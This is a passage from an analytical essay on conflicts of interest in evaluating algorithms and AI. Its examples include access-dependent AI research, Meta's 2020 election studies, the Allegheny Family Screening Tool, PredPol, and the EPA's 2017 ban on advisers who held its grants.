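The model omits that most researchers dislike misleading people whether or not anyone catches them, that a well-founded criticism can make a career, and that some companies want to hear about flaws they can fix. These omissions make softening look more attractive than it is. On the other hand, the model treats softening as all or nothing, while a researcher who moves a bad result to an appendix runs little risk of exposure and may not even notice she is softening it. The model also omits the company's choice of whom to admit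 and the effect of punishing one critic, which raises everyone else's estimate of p.

The idea that AI researchers soften reports to keep access rests on an argument about incentives, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. Bak-Coleman and colleagues have a similar worry about social media research. They think researchers who fear losing official access to data may be less willing to publish work based on data they collected in other ways. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, also argues that AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations, cannot address the pressure that the prospect of future access creates.

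### Meta and the 2020 election

The best-documented case of company-controlled access comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. Both already had ties to the company. They could choose colleagues only from people who had been involved in Social Science One, an earlier program through which Meta shared data. Meta had to approve every experimental design. It also paid for the project, and its staff handled the raw data to protect users' privacy.

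The project had serious safeguards. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over what the papers said. Meta could not veto a result just because it disliked it. The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so outsiders could see if it later changed them. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the work as an independent rapporteur and was free to report on it publicly.

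Wagner published his assessment in *Science* in July 2023, when the first papers came out. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think the project, which he called "independence by permission", should be a model for later collaborations. One of his reasons was that outsiders could not tell what information they were missing. Meta's employees understood the company's data and code, and it was not clear why they would want to reveal everything to the academics.

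In one of the experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues spent three months showing some Facebook users the newest posts first instead of the normal feed, which an algorithm ranks. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on how polarized they were. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had changed the normal feed while the experiment was running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put the number of temporary measures against harmful content at 63. They say the measures reduced such content during the study, and compare them to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. They also say the journal's reviewers and editors could not take the measures into account because Guess's paper did not disclose them.

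The changes matter because the normal feed was the experiment's baseline. If the emergency measures made that feed cleaner than usual, the experiment may still be a fair test of the feed Facebook ran in late 2020, but it is a worse guide to what the algorithm does at other times.

The researchers stood by their study. The collaboration defends its work in general by saying that it registered its plans and "didn't hide any of the results". That is a good defense against a charge of burying results, but it is weaker here because registration commits the researchers, not the company that runs the platform. Another study from the project disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. Such a list is useful, but it can be complete only if the company tells the researchers everything it changed.

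Meta had an obvious reason to act against harmful content around a tense election, so the timing of the changes does not prove that it was trying to influence the research, though the effect on the study is the same whatever its motive.

The same thing could happen in a trial of government AI. Under the federal terms, OpenAI may update its services periodically and has to notify the customer only if an update materially reduces what the services can do. An agency that compared caseworkers with and without a chatbot for six months might unknowingly test two versions of the chatbot. The agency could avoid this by having the supplier keep the same version throughout the trial or log any changes for the evaluator.

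Restrictions on data can also prevent academics from studying the most important question. In a later collaboration with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes research transparency, Meta agreed to give four labs data about teenagers who use its platforms. The labs may not request the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared. This restriction has obvious privacy reasons, but it means the labs cannot check one of Meta's internal findings, however independent they are in other respects. Meta found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others.

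### Legal protection for outside testing

Researchers can avoid a company's access program by using their own accounts or by scraping, which means collecting public material with automated tools, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. It also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but the risk of a similar suit might still lead a university lawyer to advise a professor to choose another topic.

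That same month Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI systems in good faith. AI companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a project by suspending an account, without going to court.

HackerOne runs programs in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides wording that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, exempts it "on a limited basis" from terms of service that would interfere, and promises not to sue the researcher. This would help the professor who wants to test a benefits chatbot's safeguards.

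But a safe harbor binds only companies that adopt it, and only for research reported to them while their program is active. It also covers only systems the company owns or controls. The benefits chatbot might involve the state, a contractor and OpenAI, so the professor could need a promise from each. And a company that promises not to sue her can still refuse to renew her credits or show her an unreleased model. Safe harbor therefore protects critics outside the access programs much more than those who depend on one.

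US law only partly protects researchers who study AI models without the company's agreement. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether a test for racial bias would count as security research. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks so that they could study bias and other harmful behavior in AI systems. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' terms of service rather than the ban.

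Governments that buy AI could make a safe harbor for evaluators a condition of the contract without waiting for such a law. The safe harbor would cover the systems they use, but not the rest of the supplier's business.

### Letting a regulator decide who gets access

Kirkham wants a "fair, merit-based and independent process" to decide which academics can study large technology companies. He also suggests that conferences and journals refuse papers based on resources that other academics had no fair chance to use. Such a rule would remove the advantage of being a company's favorite, but it might also have prevented the publication of the 2020 election studies, which were informative despite their faults.

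The European Union has adopted something close to Kirkham's independent process. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" get internal data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). A national regulator vets the applicants, who must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to protect the data, and make their results freely available to the public. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, or the measures platforms take against those risks.

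The company can ask the regulator to change a request if the company does not have the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It cannot refuse a request because it disliked the researcher's last paper, so criticizing the company should carry little risk of losing access to data obtained this way. The researcher may still hesitate to criticize the company because she wants its credits or a job there.

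The act became fully applicable in February 2024, but vetted researchers had to wait for access to internal data until detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. The clearest enforcement has come under a separate part of Article 40, which covers data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access. Researchers with a complaint now have the backing of a regulator, which nobody in the 2020 election project had.

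Researchers with a legal right to data may still receive flawed data. Those in Social Science One waited almost two years for their dataset, and several papers had come out before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings had been identified. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect similar problems under the Digital Services Act. Regulators could reduce them by auditing samples of the data that platforms provide.

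The larger limit for government AI is that Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines. A chatbot with a widely used search function might qualify as a search engine, but a model sold to an agency under contract does not qualify just because the company that sells it runs a large platform. Article 40 would not help a professor studying an American state's benefits chatbot. She would need the state to have negotiated her access before it signed the contract, while the supplier could still lose the sale.

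## Universities that help build a government algorithm and then judge it

Researchers who build an algorithm for a government rarely need a company's permission to examine it. They know what data went into it and have often spent years with the staff who use it, but they also want it to succeed. Nobody seems to have measured how much that desire affects evaluations of government AI, but education researchers have measured its effect on evaluations of school programs, which developers also sell to public bodies and then test.

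### The developer effect in education

Evaluations done or commissioned by a program's developers tend to report larger benefits than independent ones, a pattern called the developer effect. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of research on school programs. They compared effect sizes, which express how much better pupils did with a program than without it, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary).

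Wolf and colleagues found that, among evaluations of the same program, those that developers had conducted or funded reported effects 1.7 times as large as the independent ones. If independent researchers found that a reading program raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, its developer would typically report 0.17. Comparing evaluations of the same program matters because developers with good programs might be more willing to pay for studies. The team also adjusted for other features of the studies and programs. It concluded in its abstract, reprinted in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, that the programs developers evaluated "were not simply more effective" than the others. One member of the team, Robert Slavin, had co-developed Success for All, a widely used reading program, so the finding reflected poorly on developers like him.

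Part of the explanation seems to be that developers withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation funder who expects a report whatever the result, while a developer who paid for the trial can choose not to publish it. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this, though they say the cause of the effect is not clear.

Developers can also choose a favorable test. Alan Cheung and Slavin's 2016 review of 645 studies found effects about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests, according to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin later examined 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral, an education research site. They separated independent tests of a whole subject, independent tests of a narrower skill, tests made by the program's developer and tests made by the study's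 authors. Effects were again larger on the tests made by people with a stake in the program. A vocabulary program will do well if the test uses the words it taught, and that result can be honest without showing that students became better readers, which is what the school wanted.

Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan found a similar pattern in 2005 when they reviewed evaluations of programs meant to reduce reoffending. The effects were larger when the evaluators had been closely involved in setting up the program.

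### Bias or closer attention to delivery

Petrosino and Soydan discussed two explanations. The cynical one is that developers bias their studies, knowingly or not. The other is that developers make sure the staff deliver the program properly, by training them, visiting often and fixing problems, so the program actually works better when the developers are around. On this view, the developer's result and the independent result can both be right, because the independent study measures the program as it ordinarily runs, without that extra support.

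Closer attention probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because it gives nobody a reason to suppress a report and should raise scores on an independent test as well as on the developer's own. Nobody has worked out how much of the 1.7 each explanation accounts for.

A government buyer may not need to know which explanation is right. If the developer won't be on hand after the sale, the buyer should expect something closer to the independent figure either way. Delivering an algorithm means providing clean data, training caseworkers and setting sensible rules for overriding the score. A county that keeps the developers on contract for ten years might get the benefits they report, but another county that copies the tool might not.

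### Who built and checked the Allegheny tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the best-studied example of an algorithm that academics built for a government and then helped to judge. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016 to score reports of suspected child neglect. For each report, the tool draws on county records about the people in it, including earlier child-welfare reports, jail records and behavioral health services. It estimates the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years, then converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 means the estimate is in the top 5% of estimates for the historical records on which the developers tested the tool. Reports of abuse or severe neglect bypass the score because state law requires an investigation of every such report.

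Screeners see one result for the whole household, based mainly on its highest-scoring child. In its April 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described the rules then in force. If the score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, it defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and often do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

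The county invited proposals in 2014. It received 15, according to a public records request cited in Lipton's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. Before the launch, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley reviewed the project's ethics. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls this analysis "independent".

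That is hard to reconcile with the developers' own report, which the county reprinted in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The report lists Dare and Gambrill as members of the consortium that won the development contract. Wexler (2018), who runs a campaign group critical of child-welfare agencies, complained in a letter to the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that one of the two was a colleague and co-author of one of the designers. Ethicists inside a project can do a lot of good, because they can object while the design is still easy to change. But readers who see the word "independent" will assume the reviewers had no connection to the bid.

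The county handled the other evaluations better by giving them to organizations that had not built the tool. In December 2015, eight months before the launch, it issued a second call for proposals. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, won the contract to study how the tool changed screeners' work and what they thought of it. Stanford University won the contract to measure the tool's impact.

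### Whether the tool made screening more accurate

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterward. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator found enough wrong to take further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within two months. It counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

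By this measure, decisions to investigate became more accurate, though some of the gain faded. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged 4 to 6. The county had stopped requiring home visits for that age group when it introduced the tool, which could explain the decline. One of the county's main hopes was that different screeners would treat similar families alike. The evaluators found no improvement in this, although only 11 screeners had handled enough reports to compare.

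Screeners often disagreed with the score. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that they investigated 61% of the children the software recommended for automatic investigation and 31% of those at low risk. This limited how much good or harm the tool could have done.

The second Stanford evaluation casts some doubt on the accuracy result. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, examined about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. They found that screeners now investigated higher-scoring children. If the tool picks out the families who most need help, investigators should have opened cases at a higher rate, but the rate was 8 percentage points lower.

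The tool may not have caused the decline, because case openings also fell for reports of abuse, which the tool doesn't affect. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, puts the two declines at 20% and 18.4%, so some other policy change probably caused most of both. Another change could also explain the earlier gain. The 2019 evaluation left out the abuse reports, so it could not show whether they had improved too.

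The results for removals from home were slightly better. Removals in the six months after a neglect investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points after abuse reports. The evaluators warned that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies that came with it, or say what would have happened without COVID-19.

A team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University asked instead whether the tool would be more accurate than the screeners if it made the decisions alone. They first found that it would, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county sent better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported the opposite in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for screeners using it. They concluded that the data could not settle which was more accurate.

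They also doubted that the comparison was fair to the screeners, who try to judge whether a child is in danger now, while the tool estimates whether a court will order a removal within two years. Removal is also partly the agency's own decision. If investigations lead to removals, a high score that triggers an investigation can make the predicted removal more likely. The education researchers' problem with homemade tests arises here too, because the developers chose the outcome that the tool predicts and others then used that outcome to judge the tool.

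The score may still be useful. During the tool's first year, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Screeners had evidently noticed from other information that something was wrong. The correct scores reflected something that experienced people also recognized, but the study equally suggests that they could often recognize it without the tool's help.

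### Two answers on racial disparity

The studies seem to contradict each other most on race. Stapleton and colleagues say screeners reduced the racial disparities in the algorithm. According to the county's 2024 review, the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". The Carnegie Mellon team's corrected figures, which cover neglect reports that screeners were free to accept or reject, show that both statements can be true.

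| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have produced by far the largest gap. Screeners with the tool produced about the same gap as screeners without it, or a slightly smaller one. Stapleton and colleagues chose not to emphasize this before-and-after comparison because other things changed at the same time.

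The 17.9-point gap also assumes that the county investigates every child the tool rates as high risk, which was 58% of the children. If the county investigated only those whose scores triggered the automatic recommendation, the same data show that it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the screeners' gap.

Two of the tool's developers also studied its effect on racial disparities. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) used county records from 2010 to 2020 to measure how the gap in investigations between Black and white children changed after the county began using the tool. The gap shrank by 19% overall and by 46%, or 2.7 percentage points, among children with the same score.

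They dismiss the tool-alone comparison as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair point about 2016 to 2018, but the comparison also shows what a county could expect if it pushes screeners to follow the score more closely. In its 2019 summary, the county treated screeners' frequent disagreement with the tool as a problem to work on, and some screeners told researchers in 2022 that they felt pressure to follow it.

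A tool whose scores have a large racial gap can still narrow the racial gap in screeners' decisions. Suppose screeners have been investigating Black children more often than white children whose records look equally worrying. A score of 19 for a white child may then prompt a new investigation, and a score of 4 for a Black child may prevent one. Black and white children with the same score are then treated more equally, even though more Black children have high scores.

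The second Stanford evaluation also looked at racial gaps, and the county presented the evaluation's results alongside those of the developers' study. The table shows the share of the earlier gap that disappeared.

| Outcome | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 32% (not significant) | 46% |
| Case opened | 92% | 91% |
| Child removed from home | 100% (not significant) | 73% |

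The agreement suggests that the developers did not exaggerate much, but the two studies are not fully independent. Both use the county's records, and for investigations both compare children with similar scores, so they rely on the tool's score to determine which children are alike. If the score overstates the risk to Black children, treating equal scores equally would leave some unfairness in place. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation depends on the score being equally predictive for both groups, and that their paper does not address whether the tool made families better off.

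According to the county's account of the first Stanford evaluation, the gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed partly because investigators opened cases on more white children. That is good if those children needed help, but it doesn't benefit Black families, whose own chance of having a case opened could stay the same.

### The audit of the tool's design

In *The Devil is in the Details* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, examined the developers' choices. They obtained records from the county on reports made between 2010 and 2014, and the weights the model gives to each piece of information. Applied to these records, the county's rules would have labeled 33% of households with a Black member as high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

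Much of the difference came from giving each household the score of its highest-scoring child. When each child had a separate score, Black and non-Black families got most scores about equally often. The developers had mainly reported the tool's performance for individual children, although screeners see one result per household. When the auditors measured performance the way the county used the tool, it sometimes looked worse and more unequal.

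They also retrained the model without some of its most contentious information. A record of juvenile probation, for example, affected 27% of households with a Black member and 9% of others. The developers had measured the model's accuracy by the chance that it ranks a child who was later removed above one who wasn't, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the probation data lowered this figure from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing every permanent mark, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail, had the same tiny effect. The county could apparently have spared these families the extra suspicion with almost no loss of accuracy.

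Retraining the model may be the most useful thing any outside team did, because it gave the county a specific choice that none of the before-and-after studies could have found. The audit examined the model and not the screeners' decisions, so it can't show what happened to any family.

The ACLU had no stake in the tool's success, but it came to the audit as a critic of the agency. It calls child welfare the "family regulation system" and ends its report by asking why anyone continues to build such tools. Anyone with the same data can still easily check its numbers. The ACLU asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published the report.

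### What the separate tender achieved

Because of the second call for proposals, the people who measured the tool's impact had not built it. The county also appointed Stanford before the tool had produced any results, so it could not look for an evaluator who already liked them. Two outside reviewers criticized drafts of the first report, and the county published the full text, including the findings that consistency had not improved and that some gains had faded. The county then used the same evaluators again. The findings were mildly unwelcome at most, so this evidence that a separate tender works is on the weaker side of moderate.

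The county still controlled much of the evaluation. It chose Stanford, held the contract and supplied the data. It decided against a randomized trial, "primarily for practical reasons", and wrote in its own summary that the choice of outcomes reflected what it had emphasized. It also announced what it would ask Stanford to examine next. The same group of foundations helped pay for both building the tool and evaluating it. There is no sign that the county pressured the evaluators, and an agency has to be able to say what it wants to know. But a team that hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

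Researchers in Larimer County, Colorado, showed that a randomized trial was possible by letting chance decide when workers could see a similar score. *Better Together* (2025), the report on the trial, found that the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-scoring children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, access to the score also reduced the number of children who went to the hospital with injuries. This is better evidence than anything from Allegheny County, because access was randomized and because a child-welfare agency doesn't decide which children are treated for injuries. But it is evidence about Larimer County's families and staff. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations narrowed most clearly among the highest-scoring reports, falling from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points by Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate.

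The tender's biggest weakness was that it did not cover public summaries of the results. In 2019 the evaluators concluded that the tool's effects showed "no large or consistent differences" between racial groups. The county's press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), listed a reduction in racial disparities among the key findings. The gap in case openings had narrowed, and the county was relying on that, but a reader of the press release would not have guessed the evaluators' overall conclusion. The developers' own page, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, was more careful and described "a modest reduction in racial disparities in case openings".

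Something similar happened with the second evaluation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote that racial differences had "generally narrowed" without disappearing, and that some differences in later outcomes had widened. In its 2023 summary, the county reported "suggestive evidence" that the gap in removals had disappeared entirely. It marked that result as not statistically significant, but left the marks off when it repeated the figures in its 2024 review. The county's 2023 summary also counted the paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues among the "independent studies", although two of the paper's three authors had built the tool and still worked with the county, as its first page clearly disclosed.

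The 2024 review is also a kind of evaluation by a party with a stake. It fairly reports that some screeners distrusted the tool and did not know how it worked. But it lists the original Carnegie Mellon paper on racial disparities in its references without discussing the result, and it does not list the ACLU audit. To protect its evaluator's independence, a county could let the evaluator write the summary and approve the press release.

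### Critics who depended on the county's data

The teams from Carnegie Mellon and the ACLU had no evaluation contract with the county, but both needed its records. The Carnegie Mellon team used files that colleagues at the university already held. On April 19, 2022, county staff told the team that county staff had used different data in their own analysis and that some identifiers in the older files were wrong. The team received new data eight days later and finished its reanalysis two days after that.

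The correction made the tool look better in one way and worse in another. It removed an apparent rise of about ten percentage points in the rate of investigations, but it also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners. The main result on race barely changed. So there is little reason to suspect that the county chose its correction to protect the tool. But the episode shows how much the researchers relied on the county. They had believed that their original files were the same ones Stanford had used for its first evaluation, and they could not have found the errors without the county's help.

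The developers list Carnegie Mellon as a partner in the project, and one of the university's professors, Alexandra Chouldechova, had published papers with them. Other Carnegie Mellon researchers then published the study that critics of the tool cite most. The partnership apparently did not prevent the criticism and may have made it possible, since the researchers' colleagues held the data. This is one case, and a university with a larger contract at stake might have behaved differently.

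The criticism did not end the tool, but it had other consequences. The Associated Press (AP, 2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool in late 2022. Two sources said that Justice Department lawyers had encouraged the complaints, citing an earlier AP investigation and concerns about bias against people with disabilities. The county had already published a rebuttal of that investigation. An older version of the county's page about the tool also linked to a statement in which the Carnegie Mellon researchers responded to inaccuracies in the AP's account of their work.

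In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use. The county also advises other places that are considering such tools, so it has another reason to want good results. When Los Angeles or a county in Colorado asks whether these scores work, much of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, which also advocates for the approach.

### PredPol and the Los Angeles police

In Los Angeles, the developers of a predictive policing program ran its main trial themselves. The software, PredPol, marked small boxes on a map where it predicted crime, using a method adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the mathematician George Mohler co-founded the company that sold it. In 2015 they and five co-authors, including a senior Los Angeles police officer, published a field trial of the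 method in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

The trial compared the algorithm's boxes with boxes drawn by police crime analysts. In Los Angeles, officers received one set or the other at random each day. The algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. Patrols using the algorithm's boxes were associated with a 7.4% reduction in crime, while patrols using the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect.

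This study was better than either Stanford evaluation in one respect, because it used random assignment. Developers who know a system well and have the agency's trust can sometimes arrange a trial that an outsider can't. The forecasting result is more solid than the 7.4% figure, however, because it came from a direct comparison. The 7.4% came from relating crime to the time officers spent in the boxes, which was not randomized. Busy officers might, for example, have spent less time in the boxes on days when crime was high for other reasons.

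Brantingham's and Mohler's roles in the company were public knowledge, but even an informed reader would find their interest hard to adjust for. A reader who knows that the founders ran the trial still can't tell whether the true reduction was 7%, 4% or zero, and the developer effect in school programs is only a rough guide to policing.

Later outside reviews were less favorable, though none repeated the trial. In 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general could not determine whether the software had reduced crime, because of problems with the department's data. The department stopped using it in April 2020, citing the cost of the pandemic. In 2021 the news organizations The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed millions of the company's predictions for police departments across the United States and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poorer neighborhoods.

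In 2023 The Markup examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. This low rate doesn't directly contradict the 2015 trial, because crime in any one small box on any one shift is rare, and an analyst's boxes might have done even worse. But a police chief can learn from it how often an officer sent to a box would find the predicted crime there, which the trial's headline results did not show.

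The closest thing to an independent trial was an evaluation of a different forecasting method in Shreveport, Louisiana, by the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. In 2014, RAND reported no statistically significant reduction in property crime. The police had not followed the plan consistently, so it was again unclear whether the method or the way it was carried out explained the result. An evaluator appointed before the rollout, as in Allegheny County, might at least have made sure the Los Angeles police kept the records their inspector general later needed.

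## What environmental and drug regulation learned about dependent experts

Governments relied on experts with conflicts of interest long before they bought AI. Regulatory science is research done to inform a regulator's decisions, such as toxicology for a pollution limit. Few people know any one pollutant well. Some of them work for companies that would have to pay to meet a stricter limit, and many of the others run university labs on grants from the regulator that wants their advice. A state that needs its benefits chatbot evaluated faces a similar choice between the supplier's engineers and professors who hope for more work from the state.

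Regulators have tried excluding the academics they fund, sharing the cost of research with the companies they regulate, and paying universities to work alongside them.

### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

On October 31, 2017, Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's 22 advisory committees, which cover matters such as air quality limits and pesticides. The ban did not apply to state, tribal or local government agencies that received grants.

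A memo published with the directive said that a grant "can create the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's objectivity. The EPA had calculated that members of three of its science boards received up to $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving (Neeley, 2019, *Politics And The EPA*). Pruitt and others also thought the committees were biased toward regulation, according to *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

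The EPA already had rules for these conflicts. Denise Cote (2020), a federal judge in New York, described them in her ruling in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. Candidates disclosed their finances before joining a committee, and ethics officials then reviewed each member's activities. Members could not take part in matters affecting a project funded by their own EPA grant. If a committee discussed a member's own research, the member withdrew, and the public minutes recorded the withdrawal. White House guidance from 2005 said that a scientist who won a grant through peer review could generally give the agency independent advice "on other projects".

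The ban made scientists choose between the grant and the committee seat. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was serving on a panel that reviewed the science of airborne particles when the EPA contacted him in March 2018. He kept his grant, and the agency removed him from the panel.

### What happened to the committees

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the membership of EPA advisory committees during roughly the first 15 months of the Trump administration with the same period under President Obama (*EPA Advisory Committees*, 2019). The share of academics fell sharply on two boards.

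| Board | Jan. 2009 | March 2010 | Jan. 2017 | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | 83% | 82% | 77% | 50% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | 55% | 56% | 65% | 20% |

The second board is small, so its 45-point drop was a fall from 11 academics to three. Over the same period, its government members rose from three to six and its industry members from one to three.

The ban probably caused only part of this. The same directive also called for the EPA to rotate members more often and appoint more state, tribal and local officials, and both changes would tend to reduce the number of academics. The EPA also said high turnover on the smaller board was inevitable, because one member had resigned and five had already served six years. GAO found notable changes in composition, regional balance or turnover on only four of the 18 EPA committees it examined.

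The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for one stakeholder group. This reasoning treats professors as an interest group like the chemical industry. Academics may well share some assumptions, but a toxicologist at one university and an economist at another do not share an employer that gains or loses from a pollution limit.

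GAO also found that the EPA was neglecting the safeguards it already had. In fiscal year 2018, the EPA appointed 20 people to two important committees without the usual documents explaining why staff had recommended them. Of 74 financial disclosure forms from committee members, 17 lacked an ethics official's signature confirming that the member complied with the rules. The EPA rejected GAO's recommendation on the missing documents, saying it had used a more thorough process, but agreed to check the quality of its ethics reviews. The government's ethics office had found similar problems in forms from 2015, before Pruitt's directive.

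### Why the courts rejected the ban

Opponents filed several lawsuits. The first rulings favored the EPA, but in 2020 the agency lost in New York, Boston and Washington.

In February, Cote ruled that the ban was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly justified. The EPA had explained the new policy in half a page, without saying why disclosure and recusal were no longer enough. It gave no example of a grant holder providing biased advice. It relied on letters in which members of Congress and regional groups mostly complained that the committees lacked geographic variety and new faces. Cote also found no evidence that the agency had considered what share of members held grants, or how removing them would affect the committees' balance.

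In April, three appeals court judges in Washington, appointed by presidents of both parties, unanimously ruled against the EPA in a separate case. They held that the agency had not addressed its earlier conclusion that grant holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’* quotes their finding that the EPA had also ignored how the ban affected its legal duties to use science.

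Days before that decision, Cote had canceled the ban outright. In June, the EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal and would return to its earlier policies. It said it could still restrict grant holders in future, but it now thought a blanket ban would need a formal ethics regulation and the agreement of the government's ethics office.

The EPA was right that the courts had left open the possibility that grants bias advice. The judges ruled only on whether the agency had justified its decision. But the EPA had every reason to present evidence of bias if it had any, so its failure to produce a single example counts against the ban.

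The scientists who had lost their seats gained little from the victory. In July 2020, environmental groups demanded that the EPA reinstate the scientists. The agency replied that it did not have to revisit the membership of existing committees, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Says It’s Not Required to Review Science Panel Membership* (2020).

### Whether a grant biases advice as company pay does

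Company pay and agency grants both give an expert a reason to please the funder, but the funders have different interests. A steelmaker that employs an adviser may have to buy new equipment if the soot limit becomes stricter. The EPA would not bear that cost, and it cannot dictate the result of a study it funds through a peer-reviewed grant. Nobody seems to have measured a funding effect for EPA advisers like the one Cochrane found in company-sponsored drug trials.

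Agency money can also do harm. The researchers Kempner surveyed censored their proposals to stay eligible for federal money, and McCrabb and colleagues found that government funders sometimes pressed researchers to change their findings. A grant holder could also exaggerate a pollutant's dangers because alarm attracts research money. But if she wanted to please the agency's leaders, her bias would depend on who was in charge. Under Pruitt, who wanted less regulation, she would have had a reason to play the dangers down.

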